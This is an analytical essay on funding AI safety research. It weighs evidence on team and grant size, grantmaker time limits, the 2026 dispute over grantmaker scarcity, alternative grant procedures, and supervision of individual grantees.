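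Even a settled answer would be little help in deciding how large an AI safety organisation should be, because a "team" here is the list of authors on one paper. An institute with 100 employees can publish papers by three people, and researchers from five tiny nonprofits can write a paper together.

### Reviews of team size

Reviews partly explain why the results seem to conflict. Cummings (2018, *Science Policy Research Report*) reviewed research on scientific teams of up to about 15 people. Larger teams produced more papers, patents and citations, and he found no study in which performance fell as teams grew or was unrelated to their size. But people in larger teams reported fewer meetings, less knowledge sharing and more misunderstandings.

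Most of that evidence concerns a team's total output, which should rise with size. A funder wants to know whether fifteen people publish more than three times as much as five. Cook and colleagues note that most studies of individual research groups found that papers per member were either unrelated to group size or lower in larger groups, which is compatible with what Cummings found.

Cummings considers an official who has $1.5 million left and can support either one team of 15 or three teams of five proposing the same science. He recommends the large team if its members can work fairly independently, since it can divide up the labour. He recommends the three small teams if the work crosses disciplines or institutions and people have to combine their parts closely, because coordination then takes more effort. A study that found extra members added less to a team's output when the team spanned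 more disciplines and universities gives the second recommendation some support. The first is harder to defend, because 15 people who can work independently don't obviously need to be one team.

Cummings classified none of the studies as strong evidence of cause and effect because nobody had randomly assigned scientists to teams of different sizes. The studies that measured how well people worked together covered between 62 and 491 teams. Those with thousands or millions of teams measured only what the teams produced, so the research does not show whether or how large teams overcome their coordination problems.

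*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) addresses cost more directly. It reviews 60 papers, 51 of which examine whether research becomes more efficient as a unit grows. The table gives the results for three kinds of unit and omits ten studies of individual scientists and other units.

| Finding | Research teams | Departments | Universities and institutes |
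|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises with size | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Efficiency falls with size | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Size makes no difference | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A middle size is best | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Different results in different settings | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Unclear | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Studies of teams are evenly divided on whether size brings gains or losses, while studies of whole universities and institutes find gains three times as often as losses. The difference could arise because the main savings come from sharing buildings, equipment and administrators, which many small teams can do inside one institution. The studies measured the effect of size without separating its causes, so they did not test this explanation. Several also counted students as part of a university's output, so some of the gains from size may come from teaching.

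The studies' methods varied too much for Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues to compare their quality, so counting the studies on each side is a crude way to weigh the evidence. The choice of measure alone can change the result. One study of American universities found losses from size when it counted papers but gains when it counted citations. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues concluded that funders should decide case by case rather than adopt a general policy of concentrating or spreading money.

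### Larger grants

The research on grants is more one-sided. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles published up to March 2018 and examined 92. Most favoured spreading money more widely, but 28 of the 92 were opinion pieces, editorials or blog posts, so that count means little by itself. Nineteen of the articles compared grant size with measures of scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants performed worse or no better, or brought gains that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found that larger grants did better but did not check whether the gains diminished.

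The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely between studies. An analysis of 2,938 grants from one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found only modest gains once a laboratory had $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and lower output above about $750,000. Cook and colleagues point out that this analysis did not statistically test the supposed peak. Among 1,755 projects funded by the NIH's mental health institute, gains diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant. In a study of 374 Canadian researchers, the amount of funding explained 3% to 28% of the differences in their impact, depending on the measure.

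Studies of centres of excellence, which give selected groups large sums for several years, have mixed results. Aagaard and colleagues count Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær's (2016) study of Danish centres among the 17 with flat, diminishing or negative returns, but also cite it in support of large units. These uses could both be justified if a centre's performance improves with funding up to a point and then levels off. In a comparison of 12 Scandinavian centres, the grants helped less recognised groups more than those already among the best. Among 374 Japanese teams, centre funding was associated with more papers in four of eight fields.

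*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary paper for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a grant with 10% more money per year produced 4.3% more papers, in journals whose impact factor, a measure based on citations, was 2.7% higher. The study covered 240 PIs at one small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. It linked a paper to a grant if the grant had paid a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who wrote the paper with the PI.

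"More productive" here means more papers per grant. Doubling a grant raised the number of papers by about 35%, so each dollar produced fewer papers. A 10% increase in a PI's total grant funding brought 3.3% more papers, in journals with an impact factor 1.1% lower. Mairesse and colleagues found no level of funding at which more money reduced the number of papers, but the best-funded PI in their study had only about $2 million a year.

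Mairesse and colleagues also examined what happens when the same money is split among more grants. They estimate that a PI with $500,000 a year in two equal grants publishes 2.9 papers a year. If one grant supplies 95% of the money, the PI publishes 3.4, and the average impact factor rises from 1.4 to 2.5. Five equal grants give 4.5 papers but a lower impact factor. They suggest that a PI feels obliged to show at least one paper for every grant. Each grant also brings its own proposals and reports. A 2007 survey they cite found that American academics with federal grants spent 42% of their research time on such administration.

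These results concern the size of a grant when the researcher's total funding stays the same. A funder could act on them by giving a team one large grant instead of several small ones, without making the team larger.

In 2017 the NIH proposed to limit how much grant support one scientist could hold and to use the savings for people earlier in their careers. It based the proposal on its own finding that citations increased less than in proportion to support. Critics objected that the best-funded scientists might differ from the rest in ability. They also objected to the statistical method, which related percentage changes in output to percentage changes in support. A scientist who would publish something without a grant will show diminishing returns on that measure, even if every extra dollar does the same amount of good. The NIH soon dropped the limit and set money aside for younger scientists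 instead.

### Biases in the data

Funders try to give more money to better researchers, who would probably publish more whatever they received. This makes large grants look more effective than they are. Mairesse and colleagues' data give some idea of the size of the problem, because they allow comparisons both between PIs and between the better-funded and worse-funded years of a single PI's career. Between PIs, 10% more funding went with about 4.4% more papers. Within a single PI's career, the figure was 3.3%. The same increase in funding went with an impact factor 1.3% higher between PIs, but 1.1% lower within a PI's career.

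This bias makes large grants look more productive than they are, so it cannot explain why most studies found diminishing returns. Correcting for it would normally make the estimated returns diminish faster.

Errors in the funding figures bias the estimate the other way. A grant's official yearly amount often differs from what the researcher spent that year, which makes the relation between money and papers look weaker than it is. Mairesse and colleagues tried to correct for this and for remaining differences in productivity by using variables that should affect a grant's size without directly affecting output, such as which agency awarded it. With this correction, the estimated increase in papers from a 10% larger grant rose from 3.3% to 4.3%. The correction assumes that the agencies don't differ in other ways that affect publication, which is doubtful, but even the higher figure is far below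 10%.

Many studies also leave out unsuccessful groups. Cummings explains that when researchers define a team by a paper's author list, they miss teams that never published and people who left before publication. Suppose ten small teams each get $100,000, five close without publishing, and the others publish two papers each. A study of published teams would report two papers per $100,000, although the funder got one.

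Studies of laboratories and departments have the same problem. Cook and colleagues included only PIs who had kept their posts at one university for five years. In the British assessment, the smallest chemistry group had ten people, and Kenna and Berche infer that most of the smaller ones had already disappeared. If small groups fail more often than large ones, the surviving small groups look better than small groups in general. This bias could explain some of the apparent diminishing returns, and none of these studies measured it.

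Papers and citations are also a poor measure of value. Citation measures may penalise unusual work, so Aagaard and colleagues think the benefits of spreading money could be larger than the studies suggest. But citation counts can also miss what larger teams do well, because a team that maintains widely used software or tests AI models for companies and governments may publish little. Team size may also influence how others judge the work. Cummings describes a study in which review panels favoured proposals from larger teams over others that reviewers had initially rated equally good.

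### Applying the findings to AI safety nonprofits

A university usually pays for a professor's salary, laboratory and accountants before any grant arrives. Mairesse and colleagues note that grants don't cover all of the equipment and infrastructure that research needs, and their funding figures count only a project's direct costs. An AI safety nonprofit has to pay all its costs out of its grants.

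The difference between a team's grant and its total budget can make increasing returns look like diminishing ones. Suppose a team has fixed costs of $400,000 a year and produces one unit of research for every further $100,000. If a university contributes $600,000, the team produces three units with a $100,000 grant and four with a $200,000 grant, so doubling the grant raises output by only a third. A nonprofit with the same fixed costs and no university funding produces one unit on a budget of $500,000 and six on $1 million, so doubling its budget raises output sixfold.

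Aagaard and colleagues report that, in a South African programme of well-funded research chairs, each additional paper from a chair holder cost 22 times as much as a paper from similar researchers without a chair. If other budgets paid for much of the work by researchers without chairs, their papers would look cheaper than they were.

The 17 studies that found flat, diminishing or negative returns to grant size are therefore weak evidence on whether a nonprofit with $300,000 is too small. They are more useful for judging grants that top up an established university group, such as the $48,000 that the LTFF gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI for engineers, and for those grants they support giving moderate sums to many groups. The objection about salaries and buildings weakens as a grant grows, because the university pays a smaller share of the total cost, so diminishing returns above several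 million dollars are more likely to apply to nonprofits too. None of the studies covers an organisation with a grant as large as Resolution's $160 million.

The measured slopes still put rough limits on b. The table uses each slope as a value of b for a team with fixed costs of $0.4 million.

| What doubles | Slope | Increase in papers | Implied best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a British biology laboratory | 0.57 | 48% | $0.93M |
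| Yearly amount of one grant | 0.43 | 35% | $0.70M |
| All of a PI's grants | 0.33 | 26% | $0.60M |

The two slopes for grants are probably too low for a nonprofit, because university support makes the effect of a larger grant look smaller. The slope for laboratories is based on the number of people, regardless of who pays them, so it largely avoids that problem. But it may be too high, because Cook and colleagues did not correct for better PIs attracting more staff. The value of 0.6 that gave a best budget of $1 million in the earlier model is at the upper end of this range but reasonable.

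The finding that a PI adds far more than other members also partly holds, because it rests on headcounts. But the British PIs worked in existing departments, so hiring another one did not require another finance office or board. The closest equivalent in AI safety is adding a research lead to an established organisation, which costs less than founding a new one around that person.

Suppose a lead costs $200,000 a year and other staff cost $100,000 each. With no fixed cost, the line that Cook and colleagues fitted implies that leads should work alone. If every lead needs a separate organisation, adding staff is better once each organisation's fixed cost exceeds about $330,000. Apart Research's fixed cost might be around $280,000, so either choice could be better for a small nonprofit. If a fiscal sponsor lowered the fixed cost to $50,000, small groups would be clearly better on these figures.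 The line doesn't show how far a larger group should grow, since most of the laboratories had fewer than ten people.

The contrast between teams and institutions in the review by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues also fits this reasoning. It gives some support to putting several small teams under one administration, as Resolution and fiscal sponsors do in different ways. The support is indirect because a university with thousands of staff is very different from a nonprofit with 50.

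The work on critical mass is also about people, so the objection about salaries has less force against it. But Kenna and Berche's model counts only links inside one university's group. AI safety researchers at separate nonprofits often share offices or write papers together, so a team of three can have a dozen close colleagues at other organizations. The differences between subjects are more applicable to AI safety. The best group size is no more than about four in pure mathematics and about 25 in physics, which agrees with the evidence that a theorist needs far less support than an experimental laboratory.

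The finding that carries over most securely is that size explains little. Group size accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in papers among British biologists, and funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact among the Canadians. Nonprofits pay more of their own fixed costs, so size may matter more for them when budgets are very small. Above that level, a funder who can tell strong teams from weak ones would probably gain more from choosing well than from getting every team to the right size.

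## How much grantmaker time each grant takes

Telling strong teams from weak ones takes time, and few people do it for a living. Grantmakers read proposals, investigate the promising ones and recommend which to fund. Critics of small grants say a $30,000 grant can take a grantmaker nearly as many hours as a $3 million one. If they are right, a funder with a lot of money and few staff has a reason to make large grants even when small teams do just as much research per dollar.

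### The steps of a grant

Hazell (2026) describes the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, written after two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. Much of the job is passive grantmaking, or evaluating proposals that applicants send in. The grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve.

The first reading takes about as long for a small request as for a large one. The investigation usually takes longer for a large grant, since there are more people and plans to assess and more money to lose, but the time doesn't grow in proportion to the grant. A grantmaker considering a $20,000 grant to one person still has to understand the research problem and judge whether this person can make progress on it. An unknown applicant can even take longer to assess than an organisation with years of published work.

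A grantmaker can also improve a proposal by asking for a different budget, tying the second half of the money to milestones or suggesting a hire. The time this takes is easier to justify for a large grant. Getting a grant of any size approved takes some work, because a proposal that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to a chief executive with little time to study the subject.

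The funder then has to check the recipient's legal status, sign a contract and send the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026) is a recruiting post by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving. In a comment on it, Jay K wrote that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. Grants to individuals and to people abroad add further costs. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, similarly writes in *Closing the LTFF* that some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, and that many of these took a disproportionate amount of time. He ended up choosing which grants to consider based on what the fund's parent charity could handle.

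Renewing a grant can be quick, because the funder already knows the team. But a Coefficient Giving grantmaker commented under Muehlhauser's post that some renewals still take a long time, since staff use them to help grantees with hiring and strategy. The length of a grant affects grantmaker time as much as its size does. A funder that pays a researcher for six months at a time makes six decisions in three years, while a three-year grant requires one.

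### The attention constraint

Suppose a funder has a budget B and H hours of staff time, and spends h hours for every grant it makes, including time on applications it rejects. It can make at most H/h grants, so to spend the whole budget, its average grant must be at least Bh/H.

The table applies this to a budget of $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. It assumes 75,000 hours of grantmaker time, or 50 people working 1,500 hours each.

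| Hours per grant made | Most grants possible | Smallest average grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,500 | $133,000 |
| 50 | 1,500 | $670,000 |
| 100 | 750 | $1.3M |

Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, so fifty people would be most of them. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He also guessed that he had spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring colleagues. If everyone did the same, the 75,000 hours available for grantmaking would fall to 50,000, and the smallest possible average grant, at 50 hours per grant, would rise to $1 million.

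Time spent on rejections can make up a large part of h. If each successful application takes 20 hours and each rejection takes two, a funder that accepts 30% of applications spends about 25 hours per grant. ACX Grants, a small-grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded 42 of 654 applications in its latest round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). At that acceptance rate, each grant would take about 49 hours, more than half of them spent on rejected applications.

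Making larger grants saves grantmaker time only on the hours that don't depend on a grant's size. If each grant takes 30 hours plus 20 for every million dollars, the per-dollar hours for $1 billion come to 20,000 however the funder divides the money. A funder with 75,000 hours would have 55,000 left, enough for about 1,830 grants averaging $545,000.

Coefficient Giving made 232 public grants in 2025 and had about 70 people working on AI safety in the summer of 2026. That is about three grants per person, or some 450 hours of staff time per grant. The time spent investigating a typical grant must be much lower, because some of the 70 don't investigate grants and the organisation also makes grants that it doesn't publish. If it made 232 grants again in 2026, they would have to average $4.3 million to use up $1 billion. The grants it had listed by the autumn, together with Resolution's $160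 million, averaged $5 million, up from $1.8 million the year before. Limited grantmaker time would lead to larger grants like these, but Coefficient Giving's grantees have also grown and can use more money.

To spend $1 billion in 75,000 hours of grantmaker time, a funder has to give away about $13,300 per hour. If a $25,000 grant takes ten hours, the funder could have given away $133,000 in that time, so the small grant has to do more than five times as much good per dollar as the grants it displaces to be worth making. A few small grants probably do, because returns are heavy-tailed, but the funder has to recognise them within those ten hours.

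A fund with less money can spend its budget through much smaller grants. The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, expects to give about $4 million in 2026 and is building up to two full-time grantmakers. With 3,000 hours a year between them, two people could make 60 grants at 50 hours each, so the average grant would only need to be $67,000 to spend the full $4 million. A $25,000 grant can therefore be a good use of time at a smaller fund even if it is a poor one at Coefficient Giving. EA Funds similarly argues, in describing its new fund, that large funders work at a scale where evaluating small grants is rarely practical.

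The pressure would also ease if there were much less money to give. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If the $1 billion budget fell by 80%, the smallest average grant at 50 hours of grantmaker time per grant would drop from $670,000 to $133,000.

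### The LTFF's workload

The LTFF kept making small grants as applications multiplied. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million in total. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant stayed below $40,000, so giving away seven times as much money took nearly eight times as many grants.

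Most of the fund's managers had other jobs and gave it three to ten hours a week. If eight of them had each worked six hours a week, they would have had about nine hours per grant, or less than three per application. The number of managers is a guess, but the time available was clearly far below the 50 or 100 hours in the earlier example.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) became slower and less reliable. In 2021 it had replaced its three application rounds a year with applications at any time, which brought in projects that other funders missed but gave its managers a constant stream of separate deadlines. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose owners had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. More people then applied to the LTFF, and each decision was harder because less money was available elsewhere. The median applicant from January 2022 to April 2023 waited 29 days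 for an answer. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited much longer. The fund eventually warned applicants that it might miss their deadlines.

New managers helped less than one might expect. One manager evaluated most applications and the fund's chair gave a second opinion, but the chair had to spend more time on applications handled by newcomers. The chair at the time saw no particular reason to think the fund was choosing worse grants, though this was a self-assessment. The clearest harm was to applicants, some of whom needed to know whether they could pay their rent.

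In the summer of 2026, before closing in August, the LTFF was in what it called a "transitional period", with possible delays to funding. Under the closing plan, its managers would direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund. With applicants' permission, nearly all open applications also moved to Lightcone Commons, where first decisions were due in late October. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that one of its funds would keep passing money to the LTFF from donations received before October. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, so there is no independent evidence yet on whether full-time staff have fixed the delays.

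### The 2026 dispute over grantmakers

In his May 2026 post, Muehlhauser said that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Hazell reported that he had regularly seen proposals rejected or left waiting, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them, even though they might have met Coefficient Giving's standard. He estimated that its programme staff had grown 2 to 2.5-fold in three years. Its AI giving had doubled in 2025 alone.

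Muehlhauser was recruiting. Hazell was about to join another funder and also wanted readers to consider grantmaking jobs. Hazell describes the queue from first-hand experience but doesn't say how many good proposals were in it.

Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary evaluator for SFF, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply give more to well-known organisations. He named five, including Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's evaluators move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. If their method is good enough, Coefficient Giving could copy it. If it isn't, SFF may be doing harm.

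Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall below the funder's standard. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when the staff couldn't check again. Or it might be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons support his claim of a staff shortage, and he didn't say how common each one was. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the past year. A third suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant, which would take little effort and let SFF fill some of the funding gaps.

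Alexander's own programme turned away several good ideas because its evaluators couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them, which is some evidence for the other side. Common sense may be enough to judge a well-known organisation but not an unfamiliar project.

Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that about 50 were grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation employs ten people, there are fewer than three organisations for every grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants.

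The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who had written about renewals replied that 1,400 was probably too low and the ratio was the wrong measure. Grantmakers also evaluate people who don't yet work in the field and try to bring them into it. Abramovitch thought this made the possible workload almost unlimited, since nearly anyone could work on AI safety. He added that a surplus of money doesn't prove a need for more grantmakers, because the existing ones might do more good by starting projects themselves. His ratio is a reason not to assume that grantmakers are scarce, but it can't establish whether they are. Two funders with the same number of grantees can have very different workloads if one receives ten times as many applications.

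A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. This is the most promising objection, because the hours spent per grant (h) are easier to change than the number of good grantmakers. Suppose grants average $300,000 and staff have 75,000 hours. They can give away $450 million at 50 hours per grant, or $900 million at 25. If the quicker checks reduce the good done per dollar by 20%, the total good done still rises by 60%. It falls only if the good done per dollar drops by more than half.

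This calculation assumes that enough good projects exist and that unspent money is worth nothing. Neither assumption is quite true. A funder can spend the money next year, and hasty grants can do damage. In the same discussion, one commenter cited Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight. Hazell replied to Buhl that funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

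Coefficient Giving's hiring also complicates the claim of scarcity. It extended its May deadline because too few people had applied, but it eventually received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted in June. Muehlhauser had explained that the organisation often ends a hiring round with too few people above its standard, which it keeps high partly because managers' time is scarce. He had also hired several people straight out of university who soon handled large sums. The shortage is probably of people whom a funder trusts with millions of dollars, and of managers to supervise them. Part-time outside reviewers, which one commenter described as the usual remedy in other fields, would add hours, but somebody would have to choose and manage them.

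Parikh doubts that hours are the main problem. In *Closing the LTFF*, he argues that the field most needs to get better at noticing and acting on important ideas that others have underrated. He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that judgment, though he accepts that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. If he is right, hiring 50 more grantmakers would shorten the queue but do little to improve what the field funds.

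### When the funder looks for founders

The dispute was also about active grantmaking, which the attention constraint seems to discourage. In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap, finds people to fill it and helps them start. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and better technology for verifying agreements about AI. He wrote that this work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Coefficient Giving nevertheless closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

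The decision makes sense when judged by how much good an extra hour does. Suppose an established team asks for a $3 million renewal, and a five-hour check is enough to approve it. A grantmaker who spends another 25 hours on the plan might make the grant 2% more valuable, which is like adding $60,000, or $2,400 per hour. Suppose another grantmaker spends 400 hours finding a founder for a new $1 million project. If the project is as good per dollar as the renewal, and both the money and the founder would otherwise have been idle, each of those hours adds $2,500. The renewal moves far more dollars per hour of staff time, but an extra hour spent on it does no more good than an hour spent finding the founder.

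When a funder has limited time and the applications need equally careful study, there is a case for favouring the largest grants. But a small first grant to a new organisation can be a better use of time, especially if the organisation grows and the funder can later renew the grant quickly.

The example makes active grantmaking look better than it is, because good founders are seldom idle. After some work at an incubator, Buhl suspected that founding one organisation oneself is usually more effective than persuading others to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and people with enough talent are often already doing something as good. Muehlhauser anticipated a similar worry and replied that much of his team's success had come from people outside its own networks.

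Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the dispute depended mainly on whether active grantmaking succeeds. He thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects, and he hadn't seen evidence that they could. Muehlhauser reports strong success but gives no figures, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't easily check either statement.

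Open applications can bring in projects that a funder wouldn't have known to ask for, a benefit that staff hours don't measure. EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to such projects. A funder that looks for founders is unlikely to find them, because it starts from its own view of what is missing. If a funder ends its open call to save time, it loses some of these ideas and never learns what they were.

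### Cheaper ways to decide small grants

BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants, which totaled about $3.5 million, would have taken 59,000 hours at 50 hours each. That is most of the 75,000 hours in the example above, for less than 1% of the money. BlueDot had about one full-time grantmaker in the summer of 2026. If that was still true in the autumn, it could have spent only about an hour on each grant. An hour is enough to catch an obvious fraud or a hopeless plan, but it leaves little time to call referees or improve a proposal. With an average grant of $3,000, a mistake wastes little money, so a fast decision is probably right, but it would be much riskier for a $300,000 grant.

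Manifund's regrantors, who usually have other jobs in the field, save time by relying on what they already know. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, they made 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, totaling $2 million, or about $14,000 each. Their published reasons are often a few sentences long. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, asked Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000, because he already thought highly of its work.

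The drawback is that a grant may get no independent second opinion, and regrantors often know the people they fund. Some disclose these ties, as one did when she gave $50,000 to an organisation that was working with her employer. Regrantors are also short of time. Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming by AI models, but he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, an established organisation that runs websites and a conference venue. He acknowledged that this was outside his plan. Eight projects received more than half of the $2 million. This suggests that regrantors find fewer unknown projects than the number of grants implies, though it isn't necessarily a mistake to concentrate the money.

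SFF instead asks temporary evaluators to judge many applicants in one round. Applicants are guaranteed a place only if somebody with a small budget for early "speculation grants" has already backed them, though evaluators can add others. The evaluators skim every application in the round but study only some closely. This concentrates the work into a month or two and lets SFF recruit people who wouldn't take a permanent job. But applicants wait months for a decision, and those without a speculation grant may get no evaluation. Muehlhauser also doubted that SFF's evaluators would have made all the same choices with more time and more private information.

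The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* planned for six evaluators to distribute $10 million to $20 million in the largest track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to give $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year, but the autumn results put the main round alone at $63 million. The money rose by more than 80% from 2025, while the number of grants rose by only about 30%. Most of the increase therefore went into larger grants, as we would expect if grantmakers' attention is limited.

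Lightcone Commons uses much the same method but requires less work from each evaluator, who ranks projects by priority. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, plans a round every three months, with one application that stays open from round to round. A donor can spend about ten hours deciding which evaluators to trust, instead of about 50 hours choosing projects directly. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

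Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work and another 20 to 30 in each round. A screening team reads every application first, and evaluators get AI tools. If seven evaluators spent 75 hours each on a $20 million round, they would move about $38,000 per hour, nearly three times the $13,300 needed in the earlier example. The real figure would be lower, since many evaluators will work longer and this estimate omits the screening team's time.

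Applications get uneven attention because evaluators can ignore those outside their expertise. A project in a neglected area may get no careful reading after the initial screening. Evaluators receive 2% of the money directed through them, so they earn $1,000 for directing $50,000 to a small project and $20,000 for directing $1 million to a large one, although the hours may be similar. Donors can read most evaluations before they decide whom to trust, which should discourage careless work, but the fee pays poorly for careful study of small projects.

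Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* reports that the platform has decided its first round of grants. Habryka had expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million, but they probably gave more, since Manifund's November estimate for the whole year was $45 million and only one round was due to finish in 2026. The evaluators also have other work, and one of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote that December that he hadn't had time to update his nonprofit guide for donors (Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*).

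Grant procedures that take less time might eventually ease the shortage of grantmakers. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, proposed that Coefficient Giving let more people make very small grants, watch how they do, and give larger budgets to those who do best. This would give a funder better evidence than a hiring test, though it could take years to learn which grants had worked.

A large funder can also pay another organization to make small grants. Coefficient Giving already funds BlueDot, and a $3.5 million grant to it would need one investigation and could pay for more than a thousand average-sized rapid grants. Coefficient Giving would give up control over who receives the money and would have to judge how well BlueDot chooses, which it could do by examining a sample of the results. Staff shortages are therefore a good reason for Coefficient Giving not to handle $3,000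 grants itself, but a much weaker reason for nobody to make them.

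## Supervision and isolation when money goes to individuals

A small grant buys only the recipient's time, even if the funder spends little on evaluating it. A newcomer to AI safety also needs someone who can suggest which problems are worth working on, spot a badly designed experiment and advise when to give up. Critics of small grants say that research leads who can do this are scarcer than money. A grant to a lone newcomer provides no supervision, and a grant to a new organisation can leave a good supervisor busy with management instead.

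### A fixed number of research leads

Suppose a field has ten research leads, each with 18 hours a week left for supervision and administration after doing their own research. A newcomer needs three hours of supervision a week, and running an organisation of any size takes 12 hours a week of its leads' time.

| Arrangement | Weekly hours left for supervision | Newcomers supervised |
|---|---|---|
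| Ten organisations with one lead each | 60 | 20 |
| Five organisations with two leads each | 120 | 40 |
| One organisation with ten leads | 168 | 56 |

The example overstates the large organisation's advantage, because 66 people need more managing than three. If running the large organisation took 30 hours a week, it could supervise 50 newcomers. Administrative help would narrow the gap much further. If an operations manager or fiscal sponsor cut each founder's administrative work from 12 hours to four, each small organisation could supervise four newcomers, or 40 across all ten.

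The total amount of supervision also depends on who the founder is. When a lead leaves the large organisation to start a new one, the field loses 12 hours of supervision a week, enough for four newcomers. But a capable researcher who supervised nobody before founding an organisation adds six hours a week by taking on two newcomers.

Grants to individuals don't give the leads any more time to supervise. If a funder supports 56 more newcomers outside the large organisation, the leads can either ignore them or split 168 hours a week among 112 people, which is an hour and a half each. Evan Hubinger gave the LTFF grantee Adam Shimi a similar amount of mentoring, an hour a week.

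Thin supervision could still be the better use of a lead's time. Suppose a newcomer produces 1 unit of research a year alone, 2 units with an hour and a half of supervision a week, and 2.4 units with three hours. With 112 newcomers, splitting the time evenly yields 224 units, while fully supervising half of them and leaving the rest unsupervised yields about 190. Concentrating supervision produces more only if the second hour and a half adds more than the first.

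Nobody seems to have measured the effects of supervision and isolation in AI safety. In the British biology laboratories that Cook and colleagues studied, the tenth member added about as many papers as the second, so dividing a leader's attention may do little harm. However, junior members can also learn from senior ones, and a lone grantee has no such colleagues.

Supervision also affects how many leads the field has later. If one in ten supervised newcomers becomes a lead each year, the single large organisation gains five or six leads in its first year, and the ten small ones gain two in total.

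### The case for employment

Adam Gleave, then an LTFF manager, argued in about 2021 that it was hard for people to do great work independently. He wanted a compelling reason why no organisation would be a good home for an applicant, because he saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship that organisations can provide. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow than have a large fraction of the field work alone for years.

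Gleave was still willing to fund individuals, partly because employers avoid risky candidates. Firing people hurts morale, and trial periods take supervisors' time. A grant lets someone build a body of work that makes them a safer hire. He was more doubtful about independent research as a long-term career, though he said thriving communities of independent researchers might change his mind.

Other LTFF managers were keener on independent work. Some worried about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities. One manager agreed with a commenter's objection that entry-level jobs were so competitive that rejection was weak evidence of a lack of ability.

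It is also unclear who should work independently, because people who can plan and carry out good research alone can often get a job doing it, and people who can't will probably struggle without supervision. A struggling researcher might make some early progress, hit an obstacle that an experienced supervisor might have recognised in the first week, narrow the project to get round it, and have only a partial write-up when the grant runs out. The researcher then has little to show an employer, whereas even a mediocre doctorate ends in a degree.

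Independent research makes more sense for someone whose agenda no organisation is pursuing, or who needs part-time work. It can also be reasonable for a good candidate when there aren't enough jobs, as Marius Hobbhahn thought was the case in 2023.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". He wrote that it excluded many experienced people because almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. Women also seemed to him more reluctant than men, though his evidence was anecdotal. He thought many engineers at technology companies would have left for a job at a safety organisation but not for a temporary grant.

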